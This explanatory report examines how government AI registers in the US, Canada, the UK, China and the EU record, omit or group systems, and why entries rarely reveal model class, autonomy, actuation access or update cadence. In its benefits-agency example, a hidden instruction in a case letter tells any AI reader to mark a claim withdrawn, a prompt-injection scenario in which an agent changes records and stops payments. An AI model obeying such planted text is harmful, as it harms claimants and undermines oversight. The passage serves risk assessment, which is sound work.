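# Why AI deployment inventories do not show what kind of system is running

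## What an AI inventory is and what a risk assessor needs to know

An AI inventory is a structured list of the AI that a government or other organisation uses. Each entry describes one system or one purpose. Officials fill in a set form with what the AI is for, which department is responsible and whether it is in use yet. Cities, national governments and international bodies keep such lists under names such as "AI register", "algorithm register" and "use case inventory". Journalists, auditors, researchers and legislators read them to learn where officials rely on AI, and some also want to judge how much could go wrong. To do that, they need facts about the system itself, which a description of its purpose may not include.

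### From two cities to national lists

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their inventories on 28 September 2020, the first cities in the world to do so, according to Floridi in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. Both lists were short. Helsinki's covered four chatbots and a system for managing the city library's collection, while Amsterdam's covered automated parking control, a tool that analyses reports of problems in public space, and an algorithm that estimates the probability of an illegal holiday rental, as The Next Web reported in *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*. In *Public AI Registers*, the white paper that set out the idea, Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020) counted more than thirty AI projects under way in the two cities at the time. They argued from the principle of good administration that citizens, who can learn the grounds for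 an official decision and contest it, should keep that ability when an algorithm is involved. They proposed recording each system's datasets, model architecture, human oversight and known risks, as well as its name and purpose. They also conceded that an inventory does not by itself fix harmful algorithms.

The United States followed within months. On 3 December 2020, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) directed federal agencies to prepare a yearly inventory of their non-classified and non-sensitive AI use cases, including planned ones. Agencies had to share the inventory with other agencies and, as far as practicable, the public. They also had to check the AI they found against the order's principles, then correct or retire any that fell short. The order exempted defence and national security systems, research and development, and AI inside common commercial products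 such as word processors. The US Congress's *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) made the inventory a statutory requirement for five years.

The US federal inventory has grown quickly. The Chief Information Officers Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed over 1,700 use cases. In mid-2026, Das and Guha (2026) worked with 3,611 US records in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. Agencies classed 445 of their use cases as "high-impact", the federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. GovExec (2026) found 215 of those at the Department of Veterans Affairs alone. Some of the growth may come from changed reporting rules and more diligent reporting. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from 17 inventories covering 72 countries, and they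 warn against treating any of these inventories as a census.

Elsewhere, the practice has spread unevenly. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey-based report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government. Only three, Australia, Canada and Estonia, require agencies to contribute to a central inventory. Another ten have a central inventory but make contributions voluntary, and six countries have an inventory open to the public. The survey responses describe 2023 and 2024. The United States also has a mandatory inventory but is not counted because it did not take part. The inventories also vary in size. According to the OECD, the Dutch one lists over 1,300 algorithms, the British one 131 records and Estonia's almost 170 use cases. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams,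 Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than one in five of the 135 countries it covers require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems.

Risk assessment is only one reason to keep an inventory. The OECD also mentions spotting duplicated work and learning across the administration. Congress encouraged a public directory for firms that want to do business with the government. The 2020 order tied the continued adoption of AI to public trust. Haataja and colleagues say residents should be able to understand and contest how algorithms treat them, and one city should be able to find a chatbot supplier by looking through another city's list. A short entry can serve most of these aims. A driver disputing a parking fine needs to know that an algorithm was involved, roughly how it works and whom to write to, but probably doesn't need the model's version number.

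### Model, running system, use case, organisation

A single entry can mix up four different things, and a reader who wants to assess risk has to pull them apart.

The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as a statistical formula that scores benefit claims or a language model that writes text. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is an essential part of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

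The running system is the model together with its instructions, filters, data sources, tools, permissions and human checks, as they are on a given day. The definition includes the date because any of these parts can change while the product's name stays the same. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, uses "AI system" in much the same sense, to mean the deployed bundle that a user or operator encounters.

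A use case is a purpose for which an organisation uses AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the federal inventory, defines it in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) as any specific scenario in which a US agency develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. A use case can involve several systems, and the same system can serve more than one use case. The organisation is the body responsible for the use, and it may not have built any of the technology.

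An inventory can list a single AI deployment as one row or several. In November 2025 an executive at the software company Salesforce said that the US tax agency, the IRS, would use the company's agent platform in its Office of Chief Counsel, its Taxpayer Advocate service and its Office of Appeals. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) gives case summarisation and search as examples of the work. The deployment involves one product, three offices and at least two tasks, so an official could fairly enter it as one row, three or six. Das and Guha met the same difficulty across countries, since some rows described systems and others described use cases or applications. They therefore treated each row as the output of a particular reporting process, not as a unit of AI adoption.

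Confusing a model with an agency's installation of it, or with a use case, can distort a risk assessment. A laboratory's safety tests usually evaluate a model, and provide little information about what an agency has allowed its own installation to do. An agency's description of a use case shows who might be harmed by a mistake, but two agencies can use very different software for the same purpose.

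### Inside a running system

The parts of a running system are easiest to see in an agent, a model that chooses its own steps and tools to complete a task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four layers and illustrates them with an employee who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to file the receipts from a business trip.

The model reads each photographed receipt and plans what to do. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model works under; here it might forbid any submission without the employee's confirmation. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or the expense software. Without them, it could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and networks it can reach. When the expense software flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask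 permission to look up the company's policy on a shared drive, then try again. Anthropic points out that the data the same agent can access, and the stakes, differ between a laptop inside a company network and a personal phone.

Liu draws the boundaries a little differently. Liu's harness also includes memory, the loop that feeds each result back to the model, and the controls for approvals and interruptions, while the environment is the files and databases in which the agent acts. In both accounts, much of an agent's behaviour comes from outside the model, which matters to a reader of inventories. Liu cites results from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, on which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%. The same model scored 95.1% inside a loop that let it work iteratively, ahead of the newer GPT-4 answering in one attempt. Those models are old and the tasks narrow, so the figures can't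 be used to predict how a system would perform in a benefits office, but they show that the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model.

The last part of the system is its human checks, which also often depend on settings. Anthropic's users can set each action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked. For example, Claude might be able to read a calendar without asking but need approval to send an invitation. Two offices could therefore run the same product with different checks.

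### The assessor's questions

Someone judging risk from outside wants to know what can go wrong, how badly, how fast, who could stop it, and where else the same fault would appear. Four facts about the running system carry much of the answer:

- **Model class:** the kind of model inside, from a fixed statistical score to a general-purpose language model, with its family and version.
- **Autonomy level:** how far outputs take effect without a person deciding or approving.
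- **Actuation access:** the tools, accounts, records and devices that the system can change, as opposed to only read.
- **Update cadence:** how often any part of the system changes, and who decides that it does.

| Question | Facts that bear most on it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong? | Model class, actuation access | A scoring formula can misrank a claim. A language model can also invent a passage or obey an instruction planted in a document. With tools, a wrong answer can become a wrong action. |
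| How badly? | Actuation access, autonomy level | A reader can disregard a false sentence on a screen. A false entry in a record can feed later decisions. |
| How fast? | Autonomy level, update cadence | Where a person reviews each output, errors spread at the reviewer's pace. A faulty update can alter every case from one day to the next. |
| Who could stop it? | Autonomy level, actuation access | An approver can refuse an action in advance. Without one, somebody has to notice, cut off the system's account and undo the changes. |
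| Where else would the same fault appear? | Model class, update cadence | Systems built on the same model version may share its weaknesses, and a supplier's update can reach many customers together. |

Severity also depends on who is affected and what is at stake for them. An ordinary description of purpose helps a good deal with this. For example, "supports decisions on disability benefits" is enough to mark an entry as worth attention. Data quality matters too, as does busy staff's habit of accepting what they see on screen.

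### One entry, two systems

Suppose a benefits agency publishes the entry "assistant that summarises case files and answers staff questions", which is close to what the IRS has deployed. At least two quite different systems would fit that description.

One is a search tool that runs a small language model on the agency's own server, in the version the agency tested and installed. The tool's account can read case files but not change them. When a caseworker types a question, the tool finds the relevant passages and the model writes a short answer. Nothing further happens unless the caseworker acts.

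The other is a records agent. It runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, which a supplier hosts and updates on its own schedule. The agent plans its own steps, and its login lets it edit case records by correcting an address, attaching a note or changing a claim's status. It also summarises files and answers questions, so the entry is accurate but incomplete.

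Suppose a letter in one file contains a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to mark the claim as withdrawn. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the search tool follows the instruction, its summary will contain a false statement that could mislead the caseworker, but anyone who opens the file can still find the true status. If the records agent follows it, the agent may change the status in the record itself. Payments could then stop before anyone at the agency has read the letter, and a colleague who checks the record later will find the false status.

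Even without an attacker, either model might confuse two claimants with the same surname. The search tool would then give a muddled answer to one question, which a caseworker can catch by checking the source. The agent could write one person's income into the other's file, where later summaries and decisions would use it, and could repeat the mistake through a whole queue of cases overnight. Preventing this requires an approval step before each edit. Without that step, someone has to notice the pattern, have the authority to suspend the agent's login, and be able to restore the old records from a log.

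The two systems also differ in how long their test results stay useful. The search tool's results remain informative, and its known weaknesses remain, until the agency changes the tool or its settings. The supplier of the agent's model may fix or introduce a weakness in any update, and the agency's earlier tests will then have been run on a model it no longer uses. Other customers who receive the same update may encounter the same fault in the same week.

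If a person approves every edit, the log is reliable and the model misreads fewer files, the agent might do less damage than a search tool whose summaries overworked staff paste straight into decision letters. An outsider cannot tell from the published sentence whether these conditions hold. Legal categories don't help much either. The US statute's definition of an AI system covers any software that uses machine learning, "dynamic or static", apart from common commercial products. The European Commission explains that EU law has no separate definition of an AI agent and that an agent will typically count as an AI system, as would the search tool. To distinguish the two, an entry would have to record which model runs, what it may do without approval, what its login can change and how often any of this changes.

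## What public registers ask for, compared across countries

An inventory contains only the information its form covers. People outside the benefits agency therefore can't use it to tell the agency's search tool from its records agent unless officials had to answer questions that distinguish the two. These questions differ considerably between countries. Nearly all forms cover a system's name, owner and purpose. Few cover the facts about the running system that a risk assessor needs, though the British form covers more of them than the others discussed here.

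### What the forms have in common

Between 26 June and 11 July 2026, Das and Guha looked for AI inventories by searching for each country's name together with phrases such as "AI register" and "automated decision system inventory". They kept 17 national sources that listed individual systems or uses and covered at least one whole country, leaving out the registers of single cities and agencies. For their comparison of forms, they excluded Australia's source, which is open only to members, and those of China and India, for which they found no official dataset to download. They added two repositories that gather records from many countries, so the comparison covers 16 inventories, although the paper's headline figure is 17.

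Officials in different countries answer differently worded questions, so Das and Guha mapped the columns of each inventory onto 23 common fields. For example, columns headed "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision" became one field for human involvement. For each inventory, they noted which of the 23 fields it had and what share of the eligible records had an answer in each.

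Every inventory has fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation. Fifteen of the 16 have a field for the type of technology, and 14 have fields for a description and for the stage of development or use. Das and Guha found a field for risks only in the Dutch and US inventories, one for external evaluation only in the French and US ones, and one for appeals only in the US one. These last counts are probably too low, since the British template also has fields for risks and appeals. Das and Guha worked from released data and may have missed fields whose answers appear only on each record's page.

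The similarity of two forms is the number of fields that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains. Two forms of ten fields each that share seven would score 7/13, or about 0.54. The average over all 120 pairs was 0.53, with scores from 0.21 to 0.85. Chile and Colombia have the most similar forms, but forms from different regions can be almost as close, as Mexico's is to that of Public Sector Tech Watch, a repository of European cases. Pairs adopted within two years of each other scored 0.540 on average, against 0.504 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.184). Governments do not seem to be settling on a common form, so a fact that one country records may have no place in another country's inventory.

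Two of the 23 fields relate directly to the four facts about the running system. Technology type gives a rough idea of model class, and human involvement gives some idea of autonomy level. No field covers what a system can change or how often it changes itself. Some governments may still ask about these, but Das and Guha left out technical metadata and fields found in only one source, so checking would require reading each form.

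### Missing questions and missing answers

Das and Guha distinguish two kinds of gap in a public record. In a structural omission, the form has no field for the information. In a reporting omission, the field exists but officials leave it blank. The body that runs the inventory can fix a structural omission by adding a question, whereas a reporting omission calls for clearer wording, checks on what agencies submit, or some consequence for leaving a field empty.

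Das and Guha measured completion for 187 of the 368 possible combinations of 16 forms and 23 fields, which suggests that about half of the combinations do not exist because the forms lack those fields. Every eligible record had an answer for 115 of the 187 combinations (61.5%), while fewer than half of eligible records had one for 24 (12.8%).

The US inventory has 21 of the 23 fields and the lowest mean completion, at 54.9%. Argentina's has five fields and Singapore's eight, and both reach 100%, as do Colombia's and Mexico's. Ranking by completion alone would put Argentina's inventory far above the US one, even though a typical US entry has, by rough multiplication, eleven or twelve answered fields, more than twice as many as Argentina's form contains. The average also doesn't show which fields are blank. An agency that describes every system's purpose but skips the questions on risk could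 score the same as one that does the reverse, though its entries would be much less useful to a risk assessor.

### The US federal form

The US form has changed with every recent release. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) counted 10 fields in the public file for 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The 2023 file held little more than a title, the office responsible, a summary, the stage of development, the techniques used and a link to any source code. For 2024, OMB added questions on outputs, personal data, contracts, computing resources and risk management.

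The fall from 62 fields to 36 overstates the change, since eleven of the 2024 columns were only boxes for explaining an answer such as "other" or "no". Still, OMB dropped whole topics. In 2024, agencies had to report whether documentation such as performance metrics and intended use was available for internal review. They reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of entries, limited documentation for 31.9% and none for 16.3%. OMB removed the question the following year, so readers cannot tell whether documentation improved. Das and colleagues found 26 topics that appear in more than one of the three releases, but only eight that appear in all three.

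After OMB reworded the question on whether an agency had built a system itself, hired a contractor or combined the two, blanks among entries that had to answer fell from about one in five to under 3%. Other things also changed between the releases, but the drop suggests that some omissions come from how a question is worded rather than from reluctance to answer it.

The 2025 form, which OMB set out in its guidance to agencies, has a general part and a part on risk. The general part covers:

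- the name, bureau, topic, stage and high-impact status of the use case;
- the problem it should solve, its expected benefits and its outputs, in the agency's own words;
- the broad type of AI, from a fixed list, and the date on which the use or pilot began;
- who developed the system, with the vendor's name, and whether it has an authorisation to operate, the security approval that federal information systems need;
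- the data behind the model, any personal information, any demographic variables and any custom code.

The number of questions an agency must answer depends on how mature the use case is. The nine questions on risk apply only to high-impact uses that are fully deployed. They cover testing before deployment, an impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, appeals and consultation.

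An assessor can learn a little about model class from this form, which records a broad technique and a vendor. The list of techniques includes "agentic AI", so a benefits agency that chose that label for its records agent would at least alert readers that it differs from a search tool. The 2025 form drops an earlier question about autonomy level. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to state whether an AI that affected rights or safety could act without direct human involvement. No question in either year covers actuation access. The request to describe outputs comes closest, but the benefits agency could truthfully answer "summaries and answers" for both of its systems. As for update cadence, the 2025 form records when a system started operating but not whether anyone has changed it since.

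### Canada's register

Canada released its first government-wide register in November 2025 and labelled it a minimum viable product. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register. The systems belong to 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and 86% serve internal purposes. About 44% were still in development and 39% were in production.

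Each entry in the register lists the system's name, description, capabilities, data sources and intended results, along with its status and a date. It also names the institution, the primary users, the developer, any vendor, and the personal information banks involved (the government's catalogued collections of personal data).

These fields show who supplies the government. Institutions built 43.3% of the systems in-house and bought 38.1% from outside vendors, while 6.1% were open-source. Microsoft is the largest vendor, with 46 systems, or about one in nine in the register. The register shows that many institutions depend on the same company, but not whether they depend on the same model, because a large vendor sells many products and even a system built in-house may run on someone else's model.

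Some entries in the register are also quite specific about what a system reads. The entry for SSAName3, a search tool that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods, lists 28 personal information banks, more than any other entry. But 24.4% of entries do not specify their data, and some mention only "internal documents". A list of data sources also does not show what a system can change.

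Das and colleagues' main criticism of the register is that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret an output or what they do when they disagree with it, mostly because the form has no field for either. Some of this information may exist outside the register. A directive introduced in 2019 requires Canadian agencies that deploy automated decision systems to complete a separate Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which covers the likely effects on rights and fairness.

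### The UK standard

Britain's form comes closest to describing the running system. Central government departments have had to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard since February 2024. The form has a short summary for the general public and a longer part, on eight sheets, for journalists, researchers and other specialists. Officials should complete both parts, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), and the government publishes both by default. The fourth and current version dates from May 2025, by which time public bodies had published over 50 records. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that this version separates the data used to develop a model from the data it handles in operation, and is better suited to pre-trained models, which departments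 increasingly get from suppliers instead of training their own.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) lists the register's fields. For each model, officials give the name, version, task, inputs, outputs, architecture and performance. For the tool as a whole, they describe the system architecture, how it is maintained and how the tool fits into the wider process. They also state what human review there is, how often staff use the tool, what training they receive and how people can appeal. Other fields cover risks and impact assessments.

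The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), illustrates an earlier version of the form with a fictional council that allocates secondary school places. The sample record lists two models. One estimates travel times to school, and the other, version 4.1 of a program called Y-Admissions, applies the admissions rules. The council reviews the tool every year before using it and refreshes the travel model with newer data. Staff check the proposed allocations and can override them, and a director approves the result before families hear about it. An assessor would learn the model class, the autonomy level and much of the update cadence from a record like this.

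Real records can be informative too, though less precise. The *DBT* record describes a chatbot that the Department for Business and Trade runs on business.gov.uk. Under model name, officials wrote that "at the time of release this is GPT-5", a model from OpenAI, and under version, "GPT-5" again. This identifies the model family, which is more than the US or Canadian form requires, but not the snapshot (a fixed version of the model), so a reader could not match the chatbot to a particular snapshot's test results. Under maintenance, officials wrote that the department does not train the model and that its team will watch for changes by the model's provider and by Copilot Studio, the platform that hosts the chatbot. A reader can infer that outside companies may change the system, but not how often they do.

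In the same record's system architecture field, officials wrote that the platform can send requests to business.gov.uk to lock out or ban a user. This is actuation access, which none of the forms has a specific question about. The sentence doesn't specify whether a person has to confirm a ban, but it shows that a department can publish such information about a live system. A general field is still an unreliable way to collect it, since another official could describe the same architecture accurately without mentioning bans.

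A record also becomes inaccurate if it is not updated when the system changes. The *DSIT* record covers GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from government guidance. According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the chatbot's developers have rebuilt it since the first prototype of July 2023, replacing the original open-source framework and interface with a new application that runs on Amazon's cloud and uses Anthropic's technology. The name has stayed the same, but a record of the prototype would now describe software that no longer exists.

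Departments have to update their records after a "substantive" change. Pi and colleagues give the official examples: a pilot that goes into full production, new datasets for training or refinement, and a change to the process around the tool. The examples do not include a supplier replacing the model. Each organisation decides what counts as substantive, and there is no deadline for updating a record or penalty for failing to do so. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published a record in 2022 for a tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse. The record lists 46 risk factors and promises an impact assessment before deployment. As of 2025 the police had neither added the assessment nor updated it, and Pi and colleagues learned from other sources that the project was on hold.

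### China's filing system and the EU database

China requires companies that offer algorithmic services to the public, such as recommendation feeds and chatbots, to file before they launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can keep a service off the market if its provider doesn't comply. British departments, by contrast, can deploy a tool without registering it and face no formal consequences.

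Companies submit far more than a typical public inventory contains. Pi and colleagues describe a filing in three parts. The first identifies the company and the person responsible for the algorithm. The second covers the algorithm's data sources, model architecture, logic and safeguards, with a separate self-assessment template for each of seven types of algorithm. The third, on the product, covers how users reach the algorithm, how many use it each month, and what controls they have over personalisation. Providers of large generative models also submit their data annotation rules, lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Companies must report any change to the filed information to the regulator within ten working days, a much firmer rule than the British one.

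Hardly any of this is public. The regulator periodically releases a Word document with six items per entry: the algorithm's name and category, the company, the application, the main purpose and the filing number. Outsiders who want to search the entries have to compile them by hand. Pi and colleagues did so and found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations as of November 2025. Generative AI services accounted for 67.3% of the entries. Even brief entries can be useful in such numbers. They show, for example, that the AI company DeepSeek first appeared in June 2024, seven months before it launched the model that drew wide attention. But the public entry has no field for a model version, and nobody outside the regulator can read the assessment behind it. It is also uncertain whether officials have the capacity to verify such detailed filings.

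Article 71 of the EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. It could cover private companies as well as public bodies, which would fill a gap, since Europe had no register of private-sector AI when Pi and colleagues wrote in December 2025. They expect its value for understanding how AI is used across the economy to depend on how the EU implements it.

### Four national forms against the four facts

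The table compares the American, Canadian, British and Chinese forms. "Partly asked" means a question covers only part of the fact or applies only to some entries. The Chinese rows are based on the outline in Pi and colleagues, but the detailed self-assessment templates may cover more.

| Form | Model class | Autonomy level | Actuation access | Update cadence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | Partly asked: techniques, in the agency's own words | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
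| US, 2024 | Not asked | Partly asked: only for uses affecting rights or safety | Not asked | Not asked: dates of start and retirement only |
| US, 2025 | Partly asked: broad technique and vendor | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked: start date only |
| Canada, 2025 | Partly asked: capabilities, developer and vendor | Not asked | Not asked: data sources only | Not asked: status and a date only |
| UK, version 4 | Asked: name, version and architecture | Asked: human review and place in the process | Partly asked: system architecture and outputs | Partly asked: maintenance |
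| China, filed with the regulator | Partly asked: category, architecture and logic | Not asked | Not asked | Partly asked: changes due within ten working days |
| China, public entry | Partly asked: category | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

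## Which systems are listed, grouped together or left out

Even a well-designed form provides no information about a system that has no entry. Before publishing an entry, officials have to decide whether the system counts as AI, whether an exclusion applies, whether the system needs its own row and whether they can make that row public. The US rules are detailed enough to work out how officials would treat the benefits agency's search tool and records agent.

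### From system to entry under the US rules

For the 2025 inventory, officials following the guidance from OMB would take roughly these steps:

1. They check whether their agency has to report at all. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not.
2. They decide whether the system is AI. The statutory definition is broad, but in its 2024 guidance OMB placed robotic process automation outside it, along with any software that only follows rules written by people.
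3. They look for an exclusion. AI inside a national security system stays out. So does AI for basic or applied research, unless the research aims at a particular application for the agency, already influences decisions about individuals, or has approval to move into operation.
4. They decide whether the use is high-impact. If it is, it needs its own entry.
5. If it is not, they compare it with a list of 20 common tasks for commercial AI products. An agency may report all its uses for a listed task together on one form.
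6. They send the results to OMB, by 22 December 2025 in this case, and post whatever they can release on the agency's website by 28 January 2026.

Both of the benefits agency's systems would pass the first three steps. One of the 20 common tasks is searching agency information with a knowledge retrieval system. If the agency bought its search tool off the shelf and doesn't consider it high-impact, it could report the tool with only a "yes" on the form and no description. The records agent edits case records, which is not a listed task, so it should get its own entry. But an official who knows it only as the assistant that summarises files and answers questions could report it on the same line as the search tool. OMB tells agencies to report a use if they are unsure, but that helps only if the official realises there is doubt.

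Officials also can't list systems they don't know about. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an earlier GAO review of 20 agencies that employ law enforcement officers and use facial recognition. Most of these agencies did not track the non-federal systems their staff used.

Sometimes a reader cannot tell why a system's name is missing from an inventory. FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI* describes an agent called Holy Grail, which NASA staff built in November 2025 using Google's AI and an internal platform named Luna. The agent searched ten kinds of data to help officials judge whether the Artemis II mission was ready to fly. NASA updated its inventory on 14 May 2026, but FedScoop found neither "Holy Grail" nor "Luna" in it. NASA may have listed the agent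 under another name or as part of a larger project, applied an exclusion, or missed it.

### Defence, withheld entries and the EU database

The inventory excludes the entire Department of Defense. For 2024, OMB still required the department to report aggregate metrics on its AI uses, and required other agencies to do the same for uses they withheld from publication. The 2025 guidance has no such requirement, so agencies no longer have to provide even a rough measure of what the inventory leaves out.

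Civilian agencies can withhold an entry if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. They may not withhold one merely because the use is internal, or to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest.

Agencies did not disclose 353 of the 1,241 AI uses that GAO counted in their inventories for fiscal year 2022. The Department of Energy disclosed none of its 117 uses, and the State Department disclosed 10 of its 71. GAO classed a use as undisclosed when an agency left the disclosure question blank, so carelessness may explain some of these cases.

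Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the inventory does not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that the Trump administration launched in early 2025.

Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers register high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section of the EU database. Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read that section. The public sees no more of these systems than of US defence systems, but a regulator outside the organisation has a record of them. High-risk systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

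The Act also lets providers judge whether some systems are high-risk. A system for a listed purpose, such as recruitment, normally counts as high-risk, but its provider can conclude otherwise if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exception does not cover systems that profile people. A provider that uses the exception must document its reasoning and still register the system, stating the ground for the exception and summarizing why it applies. A reader could then at least find the system and question the provider's reasoning. But a provider that wrongly decides its product has no listed purpose would not register it.

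### Common commercial products on one form

OMB introduced the agency-wide form because it considered separate reports for every use of a commercial product impracticable. In 2024, agencies still entered these uses one by one, and each entry included a question about whether the use matched one of 19 common commercial tasks. The 2025 list has 20 tasks, including transcribing meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, generating code and unlocking phones with facial recognition. An agency reports each task once, however many of its offices use AI for it.

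The US International Trade Commission, for instance, had only commercial products to report. Each row of its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) has a task, a yes or no, a product name and a range for the number of licences or users. For prioritising and categorising incoming emails, officials entered "Y", "M365 Copilot" and "1-100".

Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the 2025 commercial file named Microsoft Copilot. The file has no information on the data or oversight involved in any single use, so an assessor cannot tell an office that uses Copilot to tidy up newsletters from one that uses it to summarise complaints. Commercial products like Copilot are also the AI products that reach the most staff. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes OMB official Eric Ueland as saying that more than three-quarters of major agencies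 had deployed at least one leading chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

The loss is small for many of these uses. A separate entry for every office that shortens reports with Copilot would make the other entries hard to find. The commercial form also has a column for the estimated number of licences or users, which the individual form lacks. The Department of Energy (DOE) publishes these estimates for the whole department by category of use. They give an assessor some idea of how many people a faulty update to one product could affect.

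The stronger objection concerns tasks in which the AI may do more than produce text. The list of 20 includes scheduling meetings, managing social media posts, booking travel and implementing security controls for information systems. An assessor would want to know what the product can change in each case, but the form has no place to record this. High-impact uses still need their own entries, so the inventory depends heavily on whether officials classify them correctly.

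The new format also makes it harder to compare years. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025. Das and colleagues expect that some of the rise reflects real adoption, but point out that an agency could now answer "yes" once instead of entering each use.

### What one row stands for

A row on the commercial form can cover a whole department's use of AI for one task. In the main inventory, a row may describe a single product, a project or a group of devices. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, lists the Vivid iq ultrasound scanner in one row and the Vivid E80, E90 and E95 together in another.

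One tool can also have more than one row. The Justice Department listed Thomson Reuters CLEAR, a commercial investigation tool, once for the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and once for the US National Central Bureau, Interpol's American office. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory, under the Federal Bureau of Prisons and the Office of Justice Programs.

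These double listings may be correct, since two offices may use the same product with different data, staff and rules, and an assessor would want to know about both. But anyone who adds up the rows will count them the same way as accidental duplicates, which GAO found in four agencies' inventories for fiscal 2022.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* found 102 use cases that operate with some version of Copilot. Neither this figure nor the 37 agencies on the commercial form is a count of Copilot installations, and neither is their sum.

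Entries are also hard to follow from one year to the next. OMB requires an identifier for each use and forbids agencies to reuse the identifiers of retired uses, but it lets them delete the identifier column from their public inventories. The consolidated file for 2024 had no such column, and 704 entries in the 2025 file had no identifier. Das and colleagues had to match entries by title, office and description, and reviewed the less certain pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 entries across the two years, or about 62% of the 2024 total. Some of the unmatched uses may have ended, and agencies may have renamed, merged or split others.

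### Why the totals do not measure adoption

News coverage of the 2025 inventory gave very different growth rates because it used different totals for 2024. Government Executive reported a rise of 105%, FedScoop nearly 70% and Brookings 69%. All three used a 2025 total of about 3,600 (3,611 in the file). OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) contained 1,757 uses on 17 December 2024, one day after the agencies' submission deadline, and later grew to 2,133. OMB updated the 2025 file until mid-April 2026, well after that year's deadline, so the later 2024 total is the fairer comparison and 69% is the better figure.

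The early total also underrepresented uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety. It included 227 of them, while Brookings counted 351 in the later version. Unless agencies relabeled existing entries, about a third of the late additions carried that flag, compared with an eighth of the first batch.

Even the better figure measures growth in entries, many of which describe AI that is not in regular use. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries with information on deployment were at the pilot or pre-deployment stage. According to FedScoop, agencies had already retired about 9% of the uses in the 2025 file. More agencies also took part. Brookings counted 21 in 2023 and 41 in 2025, nine of which were reporting uses for the first time. Government Executive puts the number of submitting agencies in 2025 at 56, which may include bodies such as the Trade Commission that had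 only commercial products to report.

NASA alone accounts for more than a quarter of the increase from 2,133 to 3,611. Its figures have changed dramatically over the years, largely because of how it reported research:

- For fiscal 2022, NASA reported 390 uses, of which 375 were public. The rules excluded research and development, but GAO found 277 research uses in the inventories of nine agencies, including NASA's.
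- In the consolidated list of 2023, NASA had only 33 entries, as FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports* pointed out.
- In 2024 it had 18. OMB's exclusion that year still covered research and development in general, including work to devise new applications, with exceptions for research that already influenced decisions about individuals or had approval for operational use.
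- In 2025 it had 425. OMB had narrowed the exclusion, so agencies now had to report research intended to produce a particular AI application for their own use.

A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump resulted from changed reporting requirements and feedback on the 2024 submission, and that the agency had made no major change in its strategy or actual use of AI. Many of the new entries describe unfinished work. NASA's *AI Inventory* (2026) says that many of the activities the agency submitted were "in formulation or still in development".

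Sources differ on how many entries NASA has in the 2025 US inventory. Das and Guha name NASA as the largest contributor, with 14.6% of the records, or about 527 entries. FedScoop and Government Executive both give 425 entries, or 11.8%, and place NASA second to the Department of Health and Human Services, which had 447. A NASA presentation lists 427 in the agency's own continually updated inventory. The most reliable figure for the consolidated file is therefore 425, and the higher share may come from a different way of grouping or excluding records.

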